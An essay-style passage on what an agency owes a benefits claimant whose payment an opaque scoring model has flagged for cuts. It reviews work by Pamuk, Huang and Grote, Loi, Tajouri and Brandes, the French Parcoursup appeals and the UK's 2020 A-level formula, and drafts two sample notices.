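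According to Huang and Grote, Karlan and Kugelberg go further and deny the right to explanation outright. Some critics repeat the charge of a double standard, on the grounds that nobody expects such openness of public policy or even of good science. Grote and Paulo argue that most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret explanations of algorithms correctly. They want independent institutions to establish that a system is safe, much as happens in medicine.

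The difficulty Taylor raises about difference makers is not serious for Ms A's agency, which can rerun its model with an entry removed. Judging the system by its outcomes would also be valuable because it would reveal the 130 wrongful cuts in every 1,000, but it wouldn't show whether Ms A's cut was one of them.

The sceptics reply that Ms A doesn't need an explanation of the model to prove that she lives alone. She needs somebody to visit her flat, so a right to have the facts checked would help her more than a right to learn how her score was produced. I think they are correct about this part of her case, but she can't ask for the relevant check, or send the relevant document, unless the agency tells her that it believes she has a partner. That is much less than many defenders of a right to explanation want, and an agency can provide it however opaque its software is.

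### Dependence on the state and on experts

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, wants governments to explain their systems but thinks the two most popular kinds of explanation leave people dependent on others. One kind offers counterfactuals. She imagines a child protection service that tells parents what they would have to do to get their child back, such as give up alcohol or move house. This helps the parents, but they can't question whether the change makes sense. With so much at stake, they have little choice but to obey, so the explanation gives the state more power over their private lives.

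She makes a similar point about a March 2025 American policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups. If a student learned that she would have kept her visa without a certain slogan in her posts, she and every other foreign student would know what not to write, but they still wouldn't know whether the slogan was evidence of anything.

The agency's counterfactual could lead Ms A to evict her lodger, although the rule allows lodgers. Pamuk adds that people who follow such advice make the system look more accurate. In the group of 1,000 claimants with Ms A's score, 70 had a lodger and no partner. If all 70 evicted their lodgers and left the group, 870 of the remaining 930 would live with a partner. The share of correct predictions would rise from 87 to about 94 per cent without any improvement to the model.

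The other way is to disclose how the model works. Most people can't interpret a list of parameters or a chart of contributions, so they need experts to do it for them. These experts often work for the company that built the system, and they can choose what to simplify and what to leave out. Even honest disclosure may not settle much. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate, and it has been unusually open about its data and methods. One evaluation that the county commissioned found no significant racial bias. Other researchers concluded that the scores did have racial disparities, and that staff had reduced these disparities by not trusting the scores. Pamuk complains that this has remained an argument among academics, and that county officials have not publicly defended the choices behind the system to the families it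 affects most.

She proposes a "system-level justification", in which officials would have to defend what the system is set up to achieve, how well it does so, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. Her best example is the formula that the UK government used to assign A-level grades in 2020, after the pandemic stopped the exams. The formula, which wasn't machine learning, relied partly on each school's past results. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most.

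The government explained that it wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep the overall results close to those of earlier years, so people could connect that aim with the students it had harmed. After protests, the government let students have their teachers' grades where these were higher, and the head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant both left their posts. Pamuk points out that the formula had broken no law. The public judged it by the political standard that the system shouldn't favour private schools yet again.

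That forum worked because thousands of students got bad news on the same morning and could compare their results. Ms A receives her letter separately and may assume it contains an isolated mistake, so claimants like her depend more on the agency to publish its error figures. People also need a way to challenge their own result, because a defence of the whole system wouldn't have helped a student whose school had sent in the wrong marks.

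### Different purposes need different content

Huang and Grote distinguish between justifying the use of a model, offering recourse and making a verdict contestable. Much of the disagreement is about which of these an explanation is for.

| Purpose | What it concerns | What the agency should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying the use of the model | All claimants | The model's purpose, its error rates and its effects on different groups |
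| Advising Ms A what to change | Her next claim | Changes within her control that would alter the result |
| Letting Ms A contest the cut | The verdict she has already received | The finding against her, the evidence for it and what would disprove it |

The agency and its experts have to show that the model is reliable, since claimants can't be expected to test it. When Ms A contests her own verdict, she has to find the mistake, and the agency may prefer that she didn't. Huang and Grote therefore propose that information showing a serious possibility of error should be enough to trigger a review, even if it isn't enough to overturn the verdict. A lodger's contract would easily get Ms A a review, but she might need more evidence to win, since a lodger can become a boyfriend.

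Another of their examples shows that advice can mislead someone who has grounds for a complaint. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is a vegan. Veganism is a sensible predictor because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, which tends to leave him with too much iron. If the model is right about 95 per cent of patients, he has a good argument that he belongs to the other 5 per cent. If he treated the same information as advice, he would give up veganism, which would lower his predicted risk but could harm him.

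### Publishing goals and answering challenges

A proposal by Loi and colleagues serves the first of these purposes. They want institutions to publish a system's goal, how the designers made it measurable and how well the system meets it. Institutions should also say whom the goal benefits and which tests the performance figures come from.

Ms A's agency might state that its goal is to pay the single rate to everyone who lives without a partner and to nobody else. It would then have to admit that the model predicts what investigators wrote in old files, which isn't quite the same as whether a claimant lives with a partner. It would also have to publish the error rate of 130 mistakes per 1,000, and preferably say who tends to suffer them.

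Explanations of single decisions can't replace this. Besides missing discrimination that works through a proxy such as a postcode, they can suggest discrimination where the aim was fairness, as Loi and colleagues point out. A bank might use applicants' race to make its error rates more equal between groups. An applicant who learned that he would have got the loan if he were of another race would naturally suspect discrimination, though the bank had included race to make its predictions fairer. (He might still have a legal or moral complaint, but he would need to know the purpose to make it well.)

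Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer would let the person affected challenge the decision by appealing to norms. On their account, as Tajouri and colleagues describe it, a justification has to appeal to something outside the system, such as a law or an ethical principle. In an example of this kind from Tajouri and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's debts exceed 45 per cent of her income. It cites its credit policy and a national regulation. She replies that she has just got a permanent job that pays more. The bank answers that the rule protects people from taking on too much debt and that it has to treat everyone alike.

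This is a justification, but it answers the wrong objection. The applicant had pointed out that her income figure was out of date and that with her new salary she might be below 45 per cent. She hadn't disputed the rule. Treating everyone alike would mean using everyone's current income. A right to challenge a decision therefore has to come with a duty to reply to the challenge the person actually made.

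The method could still help Ms A. If she asked which rule makes a shared bank account proof of a partner, the agency would have to admit that there isn't one. Tajouri and colleagues don't think every justification needs an outside norm, but here asking for one would show that it's missing faster than any discussion of the model would.

### "Satisfactory" in France

Tajouri and colleagues' study of French university admissions shows what happens when people have a right to appeal but can't get a real answer. It relies largely on a book by Allouch and Espagno-Abadie about people who contest their results. Since 2018, applicants for first-year places have used Parcoursup, a national platform that matches students to courses with the Gale-Shapley algorithm. The algorithm ensures that no student and course would both prefer each other to what they got. Its inputs include each course's ranking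 of applicants, which universities produce themselves, some by hand and others with their own software. An explanation of the national algorithm therefore leaves out the part that rejected applicants most want to know about.

Regional education authorities receive about 23,000 appeals a year. Applicants can also write directly to the universities, and a single department may get 500 to 1,000 requests. Universities may then send standard replies that their legal and academic staff have prepared. One head of a psychology department said selecting by grades instead of motivation was more practical and protected teaching staff better.

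In a worse case, from the separate platform for Master's courses, a course in notarial law rejected a student who wanted to become a notary, although she had good grades and had done internships in the profession. According to the book, the rules forbid choosing Master's students by their grades, but the director of one law course said that it happens in practice. The platform records the level of rejected applicants as "satisfactory" and that of accepted applicants as "excellent".

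The student has someone to write to and gets a reply, but "satisfactory" only restates the verdict. She doesn't learn what made the others excellent, and if grades decided the matter, the reply hides a basis she could have challenged. This is one director's account, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

Tajouri and colleagues recommend a real exchange of arguments between universities and applicants, but admit that French universities are short of staff. An exchange also can't create places, and the psychology professor conceded that very good applicants miss out because there are too few. An honest reply to some of them would be that they were good enough for the course, but it had thirty places and the department ranked thirty others higher, for reasons it is willing to state. Those who were still angry would at least know what to dispute.

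### What to write down at the time

A department can give such a reply months later only if somebody recorded the reasons when they made the ranking. Brandes argues that organisations often keep the evidence and the outcome of a decision but not the step between them. He proposes ten questions that a record of the decision should answer. Put in terms of Ms A's case, they are:

- What did someone claim about her, and who claimed it?
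- Why was the matter in doubt?
- What evidence did the agency consider?
- Who or what decided?
- Which rule did they apply, and how?
- What was the result, and how long does it last?
- What does the result not establish?
- What has to remain true for it to stand?
- Can somebody else repeat the decision from the record?
- Where can she challenge it, and on what grounds?

The question of what the result doesn't establish is easy to overlook. If the agency's file contains only "lives with partner", another office might take that as proof that she lied on her application, even though the agency had only a score.

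Brandes adds that a good record can document a bad decision. In one of his invented cases, a system flags a change to a clinical trial under a rule that covers only changes made after the trial began recruiting. The record accurately shows that the change came earlier, so any reader can see that the system misapplied the rule. In another case, he altered a record to hide a disagreement among the people who made the decision, and the false record passed all of his automatic checks. Software can find an empty field, but discovering that a record is false takes other evidence, preferably from someone who didn't make the decision.

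He also examined 25 statements that online platforms had submitted to a public EU database after restricting users' content or accounts. Eighteen gave no explanation of why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled in a required field about the facts with the French word for "empty". None mentioned where to challenge the decision, but these were the public entries, and the law requires platforms to give that information in the notice they send to the user. The sample is small, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked its work. Still, the results suggest that requiring an organisation to fill in a box for reasons doesn't ensure that it will give any.

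### Two notices

The agency could send Ms A this notice, based on its simplified model with two entries:

> On 3 February our system calculated a score of 0.87 from your records. Your score rose because the records show that you share a bank account with another adult and that a second adult is registered at your address. Our payment software stops the single rate for anyone who scores above 0.80. If no second adult had been registered at your address, you would have scored 0.67 and kept your payment.

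Every sentence in the notice is true, and it is a better explanation than most people get. But Ms A can't tell from it what the score measures. It doesn't mention partners, so she has no reason to think her lodger's contract would help, and the notice's last sentence might persuade her to evict him.

Now suppose the agency has visited a random sample of 1,000 claimants with her score. It could write instead:

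> We are considering whether to stop your single-rate payment, and we will keep paying it until we decide. We are not accusing you of fraud. The single rate is for claimants who do not live with a partner. We think you may live with one, because you share a bank account with another adult and a second adult is registered at your address. We do not know whether these are the same person, and we have not visited you. A computer model scored your records and picked them out. When we visited 1,000 claimants with the same score, 870 lived with a partner. Please tell us if the adult at your address is a lodger, a relative or a friend. A lodger's contract would help, and so would a bank letter showing who shares your account. Of the 100 people we visited who had a registered lodger, 70 did not live with a partner. If we do not hear from you, we will visit you before we decide. Anna Berg will make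 the decision and send you her reasons by 31 March. She does not work for the team that runs the model, and she can leave your payment unchanged whatever your score is. If you disagree with her reasons, you can appeal to the benefits tribunal, which can order us to pay you.

Ms A could answer this in ten minutes. She shares the account with her elderly mother, and the man at her address is her lodger. Once she explains both entries, hardly anything is left of the case against her.

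The agency has had to ask Ms A a question instead of giving her a verdict. If it had written the same letter as a final decision, it would have had to tell her that it was taking her money without having asked her anything, on evidence that misleads it 130 times in 1,000, and few officials would want to sign that. If Ms A did live with a partner, Anna Berg's later letter could both explain and justify the cut, provided that it gave Berg's grounds for the decision.

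The error rate is the hardest part to supply honestly. The agency can't take it from old files, because those cover only claimants investigators had already chosen to look into. It has to visit people it has no other reason to suspect, which costs money and bothers them.

### What it would cost

The second notice shows which records attract attention, so the worry about couples who register at separate addresses applies to it too. Huang and Grote also mention the worry that people who are already well off can more easily adjust their records to suit a model, so openness could widen inequality. The agency can limit this by publishing its goals and error rates to everyone but sending the evidence only to the person it concerns, though some of that evidence will still leak out. A couple could also forge a lodger's contract, but the agency can ask to see the rent payments.

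Secrecy is less of an obstacle than companies tend to suggest. The second notice reveals less about the model than the first because it omits the score, the threshold and the result of removing an entry. Ms A would still have what she needs to reply even if a contractor kept its whole formula secret. The tribunal might need to see more, but it can do so in confidence.

If Anna Berg spends half an hour on each of 1,000 cases, the work takes 500 hours, or about 13 weeks full-time. If she catches 100 of the 130 mistakes, each wrongful cut she prevents takes five hours of her time. That seems worthwhile for someone who might lose her flat, and it probably costs less than a tribunal hearing. It would be absurd for a refused discount on a magazine subscription, so the stakes should decide how full an answer people get. Visiting those who don't reply would cost extra, but some people don't open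 their post because they are ill or frightened, and the agency shouldn't treat their silence as a confession.

Keeping records can also tempt people to alter them. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues who had adjusted or falsified records meant to hold them accountable.

This effort is wasted if Anna Berg approves whatever the model suggests. The legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe notes that the law may need a way for officials to show that they didn't simply adopt a system's output. Neither a signature nor a paragraph of reasons shows this, now that a language model can write such a paragraph in seconds.

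A better test is to compare the number of cuts she stops with the model's error rate. If about 130 of the 1,000 proposed cuts are wrong and she stops only ten, at least 120 wrongful cuts have got past her. Even if she stops 130, they may not be the wrongful ones, so the agency should also give her some files whose correct answers it already knows, without telling her which they are. An agency that has never measured how often its model is wrong can't make this comparison.
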